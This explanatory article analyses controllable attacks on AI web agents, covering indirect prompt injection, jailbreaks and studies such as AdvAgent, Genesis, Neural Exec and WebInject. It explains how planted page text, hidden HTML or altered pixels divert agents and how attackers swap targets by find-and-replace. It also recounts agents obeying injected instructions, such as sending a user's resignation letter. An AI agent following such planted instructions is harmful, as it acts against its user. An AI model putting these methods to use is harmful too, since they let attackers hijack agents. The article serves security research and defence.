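# Controllable attacks on AI agents: switching a working attack to a new target, and what this means for misuse

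## What does it mean to steer an attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to complete a task for a user. Attackers can divert an agent from that task by placing text where the agent will read it. Some of these attacks serve only one purpose, but with others, once the attack works, the attacker can change its purpose and leave nearly everything else the same. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) call this property controllability in *AdvAgent*.

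Attacks on agents already happen outside the laboratory. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build the texts used in such attacks, lists confirmed exploits against Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 planted instructions. OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

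### How an agent works, and why planted text can divert it

An agent runs in a loop. It takes in the user's task and a view of its surroundings, picks an action, carries it out, takes in the result and picks again, until the task is complete. For a web agent, Xu and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t = \Pi(s_t, T, A_t)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the language model, $T$ is the user's task, $s_t$ is what the agent can see of the web page at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the list of actions it has taken so far. The action $a_t$ has three parts: an operation, an argument, and the page element it acts on. For example, a shopping agent whose user wants a particular kettle might type (the operation) the kettle's name (the argument) into the shop's search box (the element). The page then changes, the agent gets a new $s_t$, and the loop repeats.

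The weak point is $s_t$. The user wrote $T$, and the company that built the agent wrote its standing instructions, but almost anybody, such as the seller, a reviewer or an advertiser, may have written part of the page. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this outside material the data channel and classes all of it as untrusted. The model, however, receives trusted and untrusted text as one long sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that markers label which stretch came from the developer, the user or a tool, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces those labels. A model that has learned to follow instructions is likely to follow them whatever their source. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes the user's instruction and any instruction on the page as competing for control of a web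 agent's next action.

Several vendors' documents, as summarized by Damianakis and Psounis, rank the developer's instructions above the user's and give no authority to web pages, retrieved documents or tool results. Models learn this ranking through training, but imperfectly.

OpenAI published a demonstration in which its automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as an instruction and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the agent.

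### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

The resignation email is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content that the agent reads divert it from the user's task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The outside source directs the agent despite having no right to do so.

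A jailbreak involves only two parties, because the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something that its safety training or rules forbid. He et al. point out that this changes what a good defence looks like. An agent can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but if it refuses when it meets an injection, it protects the user from the attacker without finishing the user's task, such as buying a kettle. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the page, which is harder.

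The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking is not always clear. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) divides attacks by users into attempts to override a developer's instructions ("direct prompt injection") and requests for things the agent may not do in any context (jailbreaks in the narrow sense). Both are jailbreaks in the broad sense, because the user is the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish injection from jailbreaking by mechanism and conclude that the two overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, getting a support bot to recommend a competitor breaks only the application's rules, while talking a bare model into producing forbidden content is a jailbreak with no developer's instructions to override. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the two can also compound, when an injection that hijacks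 an agent goes on to cause unsafe use of its tools.

The phrase "controllable jailbreak" is therefore ambiguous. People use it loosely for a chat user who swaps one forbidden question for another inside a working prompt, and also for a seller who swaps one product for another inside a planted text. The seller's attack isn't a jailbreak, because the agent is allowed to buy the product. "Controllable attack" is a clearer term because it covers both cases.

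### How researchers test attacks

Most of the published measurements come from red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Developers often use the successful attacks for adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

In a white-box test, red-teamers have the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input shifts the output. In a black-box test, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. A dishonest seller targeting a commercial shopping agent has no access to the weights either, and may not see the agent's outputs.

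Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which it gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. The denominator varies a good deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. It divides successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging, which gives a rate of about 3% across all the models (8,648 of 271,588). Counting only the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted, the rate is about 13%. A low ASR also does not mean that a patient attacker will fail. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues ran against GPT-5 had an ASR of 4.7%, but over four separate attempts at each test case, it succeeded at least once in 30% of the cases.

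### From product A to product B

Suppose a seller plants text on a product page that makes shopping agents buy kettle A instead of the kettle their users asked for. A week later, the seller has a large stock of kettle B to sell. What does the seller have to change to make the agents buy kettle B?

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the planted text's request (what the attacker wants), construction (how the wording gets a model to obey) and delivery (how the text reaches the model). Retargeting changes the request and keeps the construction and delivery the same. Here, "target" means what the attacker wants the agent to do, and the agent itself is the "victim agent". Retargeting has worked if the agent now buys kettle B. Controllability depends on how reliably retargeting works and how few resources it takes.

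Reliability here differs from ASR. If the seller tries a hundred planted texts and twenty of them sell kettle A, the ASR is 20%. If eighteen of those twenty also sell kettle B after the switch, the retargeting success rate is 90%. A method can score well on one measure and badly on the other. An attack may also fail after the switch for reasons unrelated to the switch. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, unchanged, on the same models those attacks had broken, many did not work reliably a second time.

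How far the seller can move the target is a separate matter, and it is useful to distinguish four degrees.

The smallest change an attacker can make is to replace one value in the same action. The agent still puts one item in the basket and pays, but the item changes from A to B. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) calls the kind of attack being steered here "outcome manipulation", and gives the example of a user who wants a watch from a well-known brand and gets a copy from a less reputable one. It compares this to tampering with a value inside a computer program while leaving the program's sequence of steps intact. Because the steps stay the same, a safeguard that only checks whether the agent is doing the kind of thing the user asked for, such as buying a kettle, will allow both A and B.

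Switching the attack to a new action is a bigger change because more can go wrong. The seller now wants the agent to post a five-star review, or to send the parcel to another address. The agent must have the tools for steps that the user's task didn't call for, and the planted text has to get it through all of them.

The third degree is a new kind of harm. The seller switches from kettles to the user's saved address and order history. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, sorted harms into four groups: leaks of confidential information, the adoption of unauthorised objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions. Indirect injections in that competition succeeded in 36.8% of sessions aimed at prohibited actions, 29.8% of those aimed at leaks and 15.9% of those aimed at prohibited content. Participants wrote their attacks for the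 goal they were given, so these rates don't measure how often a retargeted attack works, and the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Still, a seller who switches to another kind of harm should not expect the same success rate.

At the fourth degree, the attacker states a goal in plain words, and an attack model, a language model trained or prompted to write attacks, writes a new text for it instead of editing an existing one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal attack model of the same name, which the company used against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the live agent. Here, the model's skill at writing attacks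 carries over from one goal to the next. The work is also divided differently, with a lot of training at the start and then a search, perhaps a short one, for each new goal.

The four degrees do not always build on one another. An attack model may accept any goal its owner types and still write texts too specific to kettle A to be reused for kettle B.

### Properties that resemble controllability

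Several other properties of attacks have similar names or appear in the same tables of results. The shop example helps to tell them apart.

| Property | What stays the same | What changes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | The working attack and the victim agent | The target | The text that sold kettle A now sells kettle B |
| Universality | The text, nearly word for word | The target, across a wide range | One text, barely altered, sells kettles, posts reviews and redirects parcels |
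| Transferability | The text and the target | The model inside the agent | The text sells kettle A to an agent that runs on another company's model |
| Control over style | The target | The tone or form of the text | The text still sells kettle A but reads like a cheerful review |
| Control over internals | The user's request | The model's own computation | The attacker runs the model on a private machine and alters it as it works |

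Universality is the property closest to controllability. Dziemian and colleagues searched their competition data for universal attacks, meaning texts that work across scenarios and models with changes to only one sentence or a few words. If the words that change are the request, a universal attack is a controllable one with a very wide range. One of the universal attacks in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* is built this way. But an attack can also be highly controllable at the first degree with almost no universality. For example, a text might work every time for any kettle in the catalogue and fail at everything else.

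The word "universal" can also be confusing, because it can refer to the user's task. Hofer and colleagues study "task-universal" attacks, which have to work without the attacker knowing what the user will ask for. They developed these attacks on cases that varied the user's task and the attacker's goal together. But an attack can be universal over users' tasks without ever changing its target. For example, a text might make an agent buy kettle A for every user, including those who asked for a toaster.

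Transferability is easier to keep apart, since there is direct evidence that it can fail where breadth of use does not. Hofer and colleagues took universal attacks that they had developed on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and picked test cases in which attacks on that model had worked at least sometimes. On Qwen3-4B the universal attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time in those cases. The same texts, unchanged, succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could therefore hold a text that covers many goals on one model and is close to worthless on the next. Transfer can also be strong: in the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Each rerun kept its original scenario, and so its original target, which means that these figures carry no information about retargeting in either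 direction. (All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.)

The sense of "controllability" most likely to mislead a reader of the literature comes from Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, an older paper on jailbreaking chat models such as Llama-2 and GPT-4. They define a controllable attack as a text $y$ that meets a list of conditions at once:

$$\text{find } y \text{ such that } c_i(y) = 1 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

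The first condition, $c_1$, is that the attack succeeds, and the second is that the text reads fluently. Further conditions can fix the text's sentiment, its style, or its position between two other sentences. None of them tests whether the attack would still work with a different goal. They control what the attack looks like, and much of the value of this control is that it helps the attack get past filters that catch gibberish. Guo and colleagues include a table that rates rival methods on "controllability", but those ratings aren't comparable with results for web agents, which measure something unrelated.

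*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses "controlled model subversion" in another sense. Its method changes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. An attacker must be running the model to do this, so the method is of no use to our seller, who can only write on a product page.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that kettle B comes in two sizes and the agent stalls unless the planted text names one, so the seller adds half a sentence. Whether this still counts as retargeting depends on the definition. Xu and colleagues define the switch as a mechanical replacement of one value by another, with no further contact with the victim agent. Taken literally, that excludes the added half sentence. Dziemian and colleagues use a looser standard for universal attacks, which allows a changed sentence or a few changed words, and the seller's edit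 would meet it.

Steering should probably be judged by how much trial and error it takes against the live agent, not by the amount of rewriting, because trial and error takes the attacker time and risks exposure. If the seller can add the half sentence without testing it and it works, the attack was easy to retarget and the definition should include it. If the seller needs forty tries to find the right wording, that is closer to making a new attack with a head start.

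*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against browser agents, shows how much trial and error can raise an attack's success rate. Its original injections, unmodified, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. With revisions and up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95.41% for Kimi K2, the least resistant. The goals stayed the same, so this was not retargeting. But using the same procedure after a switch from A to B would rescue many failed switches, and an experimenter who allowed it could report high controllability for attacks that had none. A fair test compares the number of attempts needed to get from A to B with the number needed to reach B from scratch, because if the two are equal, the first attack contributed nothing.

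The other hard case is a target that the model objects to in itself. In one scenario from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, an attacker wants a shopping agent to buy a gun, and the agent knows its user is fourteen. Suppose our seller switches the target from kettle B to the gun, and the agent declines. The refusal does not show that the attack cannot be retargeted. For the attack to succeed, the agent must take its orders from the page and also be willing to carry out this particular order, and only the first condition concerns steering. To meet the second, the seller would need a jailbreak as well as the injection.

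A simple way to check whether an agent is refusing the target task itself is to give it that task directly, as if its user had asked for it. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat, already includes this check, as Hofer and colleagues describe. If the agent still refuses a task involving a gun, for example, the gun is the reason for the refusal. It makes sense to judge controllability over the targets that an agent would carry out for its own user, and to report the refused ones separately. They still need to be reported because every failure, whatever its cause, matters when estimating how much harm an attack could do.

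Without that check, differences between targets are hard to interpret. In *BrowseSafe++*, the revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was only to make the agent give a certain answer, and 7.90% of the time when the agent had to change something in an application. For Kimi K2, the figures were 97.00% and 91.41%. Sonnet 5 may refuse the second kind of goal because of the goal itself, or the attack may fail partway through because changing something takes more correct steps in a row. Running each goal once as an ordinary user request would largely settle which explanation is right.

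## What did AdvAgent show about switching targets?

AdvAgent is an attack model that writes planted text for web agents. Of its attacks that had worked against an agent running on GPT-4V, 98.5% also worked for a new target after a simple substitution. When the same agent ran on Gemini 1.5, the figure was 100%. Xu, Kang and colleagues first described the method in October 2024 in *AdvWeb* (2024), and Xu and colleagues presented it as AdvAgent, with code, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

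Both models are long out of date, and *BrowseSafe++* found that fixed planted texts rarely succeed against the agents of 2026. *AdvAgent* is still worth knowing in detail because it defines retargeting precisely enough to test, and because its high figures are easy to overinterpret.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this study controls the code of one web page but cannot see the agent's software, the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Xu and colleagues suggest two ways someone could gain this control. A dishonest developer could alter a site during routine maintenance, or an honest one could unknowingly build the site with a contaminated software library. This attacker has more access than the kettle seller, who can write a product description but cannot edit the shop's code.

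The alteration also has to be invisible to the user. If $h$ is the page's code, $h_{adv}$ is the altered code and $I$ is the process that turns code into a picture on the screen, the attack must satisfy

$$I(h_{adv}) = I(h)$$

A person watching the agent work would see an ordinary page. The agent reads the page's code as well as an image of the page, so it still receives the planted text.

The paper calls this a black-box attack, but someone has to try texts on the agent beforehand and see how it responds, which the paper lists among the method's limitations. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows which page element the agent ought to use at the step under attack. This is plausible for a site's own developer, since nearly everyone who opens a form for buying shares intends to enter a company's name.

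### The definition

Write $o$ for the operation in an agent's action, $r$ for its argument and $e$ for the page element. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy Microsoft shares. At some step, the right action is to type ($o$) "Microsoft" ($r$) into the box for the company's name ($e$). The attacker wants the agent to type "NVIDIA" instead, which makes the target

$$a_{adv} = (o, r_{adv}, e)$$

The operation and element are the same as in the honest action, and only the argument differs. If the attacker later prefers Apple, the new target is $a'_{adv} = (o, r'_{adv}, e)$, which again changes only the argument.

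Xu and colleagues require that the attacker be able to get from one to the other with a deterministic function $D$, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input:

$$h'_{adv} = D(h_{adv}, r_{adv}, r'_{adv})$$

The function $D$ takes the page code that already works, the old argument and the new one, and returns new page code that must make the agent carry out $a'_{adv}$. The researchers tested the simplest form of $D$, a find-and-replace that changes "NVIDIA" to "Apple". Because $D$ doesn't query the agent, the attacker can switch targets without further trials or training.

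Anyone can run find-and-replace on any text, so the existence of $D$ proves nothing until we measure how often its output still works. AdvAgent also suggests that later work could use more complicated functions, and the general formula puts no limit on how much of the page $D$ may rewrite. An attack model that wrote an entirely new text for Apple, without consulting the agent, could qualify as $D$. The experiments test only swapping one value for another inside the same action, which is the smallest of the four degrees of change.

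### How the researchers built and tested it

To train the attack model, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write candidate texts, tried them on the victim agent and sorted them by whether they worked. They then trained a small open model, first to imitate the successful texts and then to favour them over the failures. The model learned to leave a blank for the target's value, so the ability to switch targets was a design requirement from the start.

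A model trained only to imitate successes reached an average ASR of 69.5% against the GPT-4V agent. Training it to learn from failures as well raised the average to 97.5%, and raised the rate in the cooking tasks from 49.2% to 98.0%. This comparison covers only the original targets, so it does not test whether the extra training also makes a text easier to switch.

The victim was SeeAct, a web agent that Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. In SeeAct, a model first looks at a screenshot of the page and describes the next action in words. The agent then matches that description to an element in the page's code.

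The tasks came from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Xu and colleagues picked 440 in which a mistake could have severe consequences, and used 240 for training and 200 for testing. The selected tasks cover finance, medicine, housing and cooking. An attack succeeded if, at a given step, the agent's action matched the attacker's target in all three parts, so typing "NVIDIA" into the wrong box counted as a failure.

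### What happened after the switch

The table gives the results by domain, in per cent. The third row is a calculation from the two above it.

| Test | Finance | Medicine | Housing | Cooking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original target, GPT-4V | 100.0 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| New target, GPT-4V, among attacks that had worked | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Original and new target both, GPT-4V | 100.0 | 88.5 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
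| Original target, text in a different field of the code | 98.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Original target, text in a different position | 26.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 71.0 |
| Original target, texts made for GPT-4V tried on Gemini 1.5 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

When the researchers trained the attack model on Gemini 1.5's own responses, its attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time for the original targets. Every attack they then switched to a new target also worked.

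The retargeting rate leaves out every attack that failed the first time. An attacker who starts from nothing would want to know how often a text works for target A and then works again for target B. That is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

For the medical tasks this comes to 0.944 × 0.938, or 88.5%, and the mean over the four domains is about 96%. The calculation assumes that the researchers switched either all of the working attacks or a representative sample of them. If they happened to switch the attacks most likely to keep working with a new target, the true figure is lower.

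Changing the target lowered the attack's success rate much less than changing the planted text's position or the agent's model. The difference was clearest on the finance tasks, where the texts worked every time for a new target but only 26% of the time after the researchers moved them to another position in the page's code. None of the 25 finance texts that had worked on GPT-4V worked on Gemini 1.5. An attacker with these texts could change what the agent buys with almost no effort, but would have to develop new texts to attack an agent that uses a different model.

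AdvAgent also prints two pairs of texts that differ only slightly. Both texts in each pair name the same target, but one fails and the other works. So the agent was sensitive to small changes in phrasing, and much less sensitive to which company or drug the text named. This fits the distinction between an attack's construction, which had been fitted closely to one model, and its request, which was nearly interchangeable. Two pairs are only an illustration, though, and the researchers chose them to make a point about wording.

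The ICML version adds a test of prompt-based defences, which try to protect an agent through the wording of its prompt. Xu and colleagues found that existing ones gave only limited protection. Such a defence would probably do about as well against the switched text as against the original, because find-and-replace changes the target but not how the attack is constructed. This is a guess that needs testing.

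### How many attacks did they switch?

AdvAgent doesn't report how many attacks were in its retargeting test, only that they were successful attacks with modified targets. Its tests of position and field used 50 working attacks from each domain, and its transfer test used 25.

The 93.8% success rate on medical tasks can't come from 50 attacks with one try each, because no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. It could come from 15 successes out of 16 or 45 out of 48. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to almost 100% in the first case, and from about 83% to 99% in the second. Switched attacks failed only on the medical tasks, but there is too little data to justify looking for a medical explanation.

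It is also unclear how many attacks came from each task. There were 50 working attacks in each of four domains, or 200 in total. The 200 test tasks could not have supplied all of them at one attack per task, because some of the attacks on those tasks failed. Either some tasks supplied several attacks or some of the attacks came from the training tasks. If the retargeting test drew its attacks from these 200, they may not be independent of each other. Two texts aimed at the same page and user request will probably succeed or fail together, so ten such texts are weaker evidence than ten from separate pages.

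The high rate is still plausible. The rate was 100% in three of the four domains with GPT-4V and in all four with Gemini 1.5, which would be hard to get if retargeting often failed. But the paper doesn't support a figure as precise as 98.5%.

### Ordinary targets

The published examples all swap one ordinary value for another. The agent buys shares in NVIDIA instead of Microsoft, or Apple instead of NVIDIA, or it looks up the side effects of aspirin instead of Tylenol. An agent that will buy shares in one large technology company has no reason to refuse to buy shares in another. The user may lose money, but the new purchase doesn't look wrong in itself.

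The test therefore measured almost purely whether the agent kept following instructions from the page, which is a sensible thing to isolate. But the 98.5% applies only to targets that the agent would carry out for its own user. The test didn't show what would happen if the attacker replaced a share purchase with an illegal one.

The attacker also replaced each value with one of the same kind, such as one company's name with another or one drug with another. They never asked for a different operation, element or kind of harm. In the shop example, the results are good evidence that a text that gets the agent to buy kettle A can be changed to get it to buy kettle B, but no evidence that it can be changed to make the agent post a review or send the parcel to another address.

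### One step is not a purchase

AdvAgent measured success on single steps. An attack succeeded if the agent typed "NVIDIA" into the right box, whether or not the purchase would have gone through. Tasks in the cleaned-up version of Mind2Web that Zheng and colleagues used have about six to eight steps on average, so the agent may have several steps left after typing. On a live site, the agent would next see a page with "NVIDIA" filled in. It might notice that the user had asked for Microsoft, or it might carry on and confirm the order.

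A test on stored pages can't settle which. Zheng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they evaluated SeeAct on ordinary tasks. A task can often be completed in several good ways, but stored pages record only one of them, so the researchers built a tool for testing the agent on live websites. The live results differed clearly from those on stored pages, and the researchers considered them a better guide to how well the agent works.

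Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They scored by step because the web agents of the time completed few tasks from start to finish, and they call for later studies to follow attacks through whole tasks on live sites. In live tests, for example, SeeAct with GPT-4V completed 51.1% of tasks when people matched its descriptions to elements on the page. Without that help, its best version completed 26% of the tasks in SeeAct's live test set, according to *WebVoyager* (2024). Such an agent would presumably fail to finish many malicious tasks as well.

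This probably inflates the first-target ASR more than the retargeting rate. An agent that fails at the payment page will fail whether the basket holds A or B, and an attack that fails for A is excluded from the retargeting test. Still, some pairs of targets will differ in their later steps. A one-step test would miss the problems caused by a share that the user can't afford or a kettle that comes in two sizes.

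The agent also seems to have been better at following the attacker than at following its user. Even with people doing the matching, SeeAct got between 61.9% and 65.0% of ordinary steps right across Mind2Web's three test sets. Under AdvAgent's attack, without that help, it produced the attacker's exact action 97.5% of the time. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues chose tasks with steps the agent found easy. The planted text may also have steered the agent towards the right element, which would fit with the finding that the attack succeeded less often when the researchers moved the text. Reporting the unattacked agent's accuracy on the same steps would have helped to separate these explanations.

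### The missing comparison

The 2024 version compares AdvAgent with four existing attack methods, all of which scored 0% in the retargeting test. They had also scored 0% for the original targets, so they had no working attacks to switch, and the test doesn't show whether a working attack from any of them could be switched to a new target. The ICML version's retargeting table for Gemini 1.5 lists only AdvAgent, although the project page by Xu and colleagues still describes the comparison with the other four.

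Those rival methods were at a disadvantage in any case. All of them came from research on making models produce forbidden content, and the "controllability" of one, COLD-Attack, concerns the style of the text. GCG, AutoDAN and COLD-Attack need access to a model's internals, which the commercial agent didn't offer. For GCG and AutoDAN, the researchers prepared the attacks on an open model and then used the finished texts on the agent, but AdvAgent had learned from the responses of the agent it attacked. When AdvAgent's own texts were moved from GPT-4V to Gemini 1.5, they succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 97.5% on GPT-4V.

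A hand-written injection would have been a more useful comparison. Xu and colleagues mention such attacks but set them aside because writing them takes human effort and doesn't scale. That may be a fair objection to writing the first injection, but switching its target takes hardly any effort. A person who plants an instruction to buy NVIDIA can replace "NVIDIA" with "Apple" just as easily as AdvAgent can. If the instruction worked for the first company, it would quite possibly work for the second.

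AdvAgent's controllability is more impressive when compared with methods such as GCG, which search for a string of characters that produces one particular result. Such strings are often unreadable and may contain no word to replace. The study shows that an automatically generated attack can be easy to retarget. It didn't test whether such an attack is easier to retarget than a plain sentence, though that experiment would have been easy to run and would have added only one row to the table.

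### Genesis adopted the requirement without testing it

*Genesis* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adopted AdvAgent's threat model almost unchanged a year after AdvAgent first appeared. It also requires that an attacker be able to point an attack at a new argument without optimising it again, but none of its results measure this. It reports how often attacks reach their original targets, what each part of the system contributes and how well the system carries over between models. Retargeting had become part of the description of a practical attack, but the evidence for it was still AdvAgent's 2024 experiment.

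Genesis is a red-teaming system with three parts. The first writes a planted text for each task, drawing on a library of strategies from earlier attempts. The second scores how close the agent came to the attacker's target, and the third turns the record of the attempt into a new strategy for the library. Against SeeAct with GPT-4o, the full system succeeded in 53.0% of tasks, compared with 29.9% without the part that maintains the library.

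Genesis writes a new text each time, so it reuses a strategy rather than a finished attack. Strategies seem to transfer between models better than texts do. With a library built on GPT-4o, Genesis succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 41.7% of tasks, compared with 44.9% with a library built on Gemini itself. The comparison with AdvAgent is loose because its test used older models and finished texts. These results are also only about transfer between models, and an attacker with a strategy that works on every model could still need a new text for each target.

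In its formal definition, Genesis changes only the argument and keeps the operation and the element fixed, as AdvAgent does. But in one case study, Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that cancels a medical appointment instead of confirming it, which means it pressed a different button. This shows that attacks of this general type can change more than the argument. It doesn't show that a working attack can be switched to a new action, because the attack was written for that goal from the start.

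Zhang and colleagues also ran AdvAgent themselves and got far lower success rates than the original ones. Against SeeAct, it succeeded in 43.6% of tasks with GPT-4o, 35.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.0% with GPT-5. Even these rates are generous, because they count a task as a success if any one of ten attempts works. The newer models may resist these attacks better, or the rerun may have fallen short of the original training. Zhang and colleagues don't test which explanation is right. They also give the size of the test set as 600 tasks in one place and 200 in another, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

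The same rerun included attacks that rely on hand-written templates. Two of them, EIA and InjecAttack, succeeded in 34.8% and 25.3% of tasks against SeeAct with GPT-4o. These rates are lower than AdvAgent's, but high enough for a useful comparison of how well the attacks switch targets. They would have supplied dozens of working attacks, and anyone could have changed the targets and counted how many still worked.

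Retargeting matters more when first-target success rates are low, because a working text then takes many attempts to find and reusing it saves much more effort. When nearly every text works, an attacker who wants a new target can just write another text. A retargeting rate for GPT-5 would therefore have been more informative than the one for GPT-4V, but neither paper reports it.

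## How well do attacks written for one goal work for another?

AdvAgent's attacks still worked when the company or drug changed because each text had a blank for the name. Whether an attacker can adapt an attack to a bigger change, such as from buying a kettle to posting a review, depends largely on how they built it. If one part gets the agent to obey and another names the goal, the attacker can keep the first part and rewrite the second. An attacker who shaped the whole attack around one exact output has to start again for a new goal.

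### Triggers that work with many instructions

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) calls the two parts the payload and the execution trigger. The payload is the instruction the attacker wants the model to carry out, written in ordinary language. The trigger is the text around it, which makes the model treat the payload as an instruction rather than as material to read. These roughly match the "request" and "construction" of Damianakis and Psounis.

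Pasquini and colleagues also define what it would mean for a trigger to work with every goal. Let $\alpha$ be a payload, $\Upsilon(\alpha)$ the same payload wrapped in the trigger, $\Sigma$ the prompt of the application under attack, and $G$ the model's output. The trigger is universal if

$$G(\Sigma(\Upsilon(\alpha))) \equiv G(\alpha) \quad \text{for every payload } \alpha \text{ and prompt } \Sigma$$

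The sign $\equiv$ means the two outputs achieve the same thing, even if the wording differs. So the model should respond to a payload buried in someone else's task just as it would if a user had typed it. Even a perfect trigger therefore gives the attacker only the user's authority over the model, so an agent that wouldn't buy a gun for its user wouldn't buy one for the attacker either.

No known trigger meets this standard for every payload, but some come fairly close. Pasquini and colleagues searched for triggers automatically on four open chat models and scored each candidate on many different payloads and prompts. They tested the resulting triggers on 100 prompts and payloads that the search had not used. The triggers worked 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best of 12 hand-written ones.

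Neural Exec's search method is derived from GCG, which produces unreadable strings with no obvious word for an attacker to replace. Neural Exec's triggers are just as unreadable, but they wrap around a readable payload that the attacker can swap. An unreadable attack can therefore be easy to redirect to a new goal if its maker tried it with many goals during the search.

These 2024 results are for chat models, not agents, so success meant writing a suitable answer without using any tools. The payloads were everyday requests, such as answering a question or writing code. The researchers left out requests with very short answers, although an agent's action is often very short. They also counted an attack as successful if the model carried out both the payload and the original task, which for a shopping agent might mean buying both kettles.

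### Attacks with one fixed target

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), also known as *WebInject*, describes an attack that contains no words. It changes the colours of a web page's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an agent working from screenshots takes the action the attacker chose. The attacker needs the model's weights to work out which pixels to change.

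Let $x$ be the screenshot, $p$ the user's request, $\delta$ the change to the pixels and $a^*$ the target action. Leaving out the details of different screens and the agent's earlier actions, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Pr(a^* \mid p,\, x + \delta)$$

which is the change, within the limit $\epsilon$ that keeps it invisible, that makes the target action most likely. The target appears in the formula but not in the result. $\delta^*$ is a grid of small numbers, and no part of it stands for "kettle A". To get kettle B, the attacker has to put a new $a^*$ into the formula and run the search again.

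WebInject succeeded about 96% to 98% of the time on five small open models, where success meant producing the exact target action, usually a click on a randomly chosen point. Wang and colleagues also report high success with other kinds of action, but they optimised a separate attack for each combination of page, request and target. Each finished attack therefore has only one target, and the method's success across many targets is not evidence that an attack can be retargeted.

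They did test whether a finished attack still works when the user's request changes. On one set of artificial blog pages, rewording the request lowered the success rate against an agent running on Gemma-3 only from 98.8% to 95.7%. The method's objective covers several requests for each page, so it makes sense that the attack also worked with a similar request. There is no reason to expect it to work as well for a new target, because the objective covers only one. Pasquini and colleagues varied both the goal and the surrounding prompt, and their triggers continued to work.

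Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, study an attacker with less control over the page, such as an advertiser who supplies one image on an otherwise honest website. They tested the attack on 163 tasks from Mind2Web, which AdvAgent also used, and got SeeAct to propose the attacker's action in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases, depending on the model. Like WebInject, MIRAGE needs the model's weights and optimises each attack for one target, such as clicking a particular button in an advertisement.

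Each MIRAGE attack took 60 minutes to make on average, and the researchers' reproduction of WebInject took 50. Making MIRAGE attacks for ten targets on one page would therefore take about ten hours. This would slow an attacker down, but most of it is computer time, and an attacker who needs only one or two targets may not mind. Neither team tested an image made for one goal against another, but no part of the image names the goal, so it could only succeed by accident.

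Dai and colleagues also tried hand-written injections, adapting them to each task by inserting the new target into existing wording. These got SeeAct to propose the target action in only 16.0% to 35.6% of cases. In this comparison, the attacks that were easy to redirect succeeded less often than the fixed ones. This isn't a general rule, since AdvAgent and Neural Exec both combined high success rates with a replaceable goal.

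An attack that makes an agent take a fixed action can also serve more than one goal. Suppose a seller's image makes an agent click a button in the seller's own advertisement. If the seller later changes the button's link from kettle A to kettle B, the same attack can be used to sell a different kettle. This works only when the attacker controls what the action leads to, so the seller couldn't use it to send the user's parcel to a new address.

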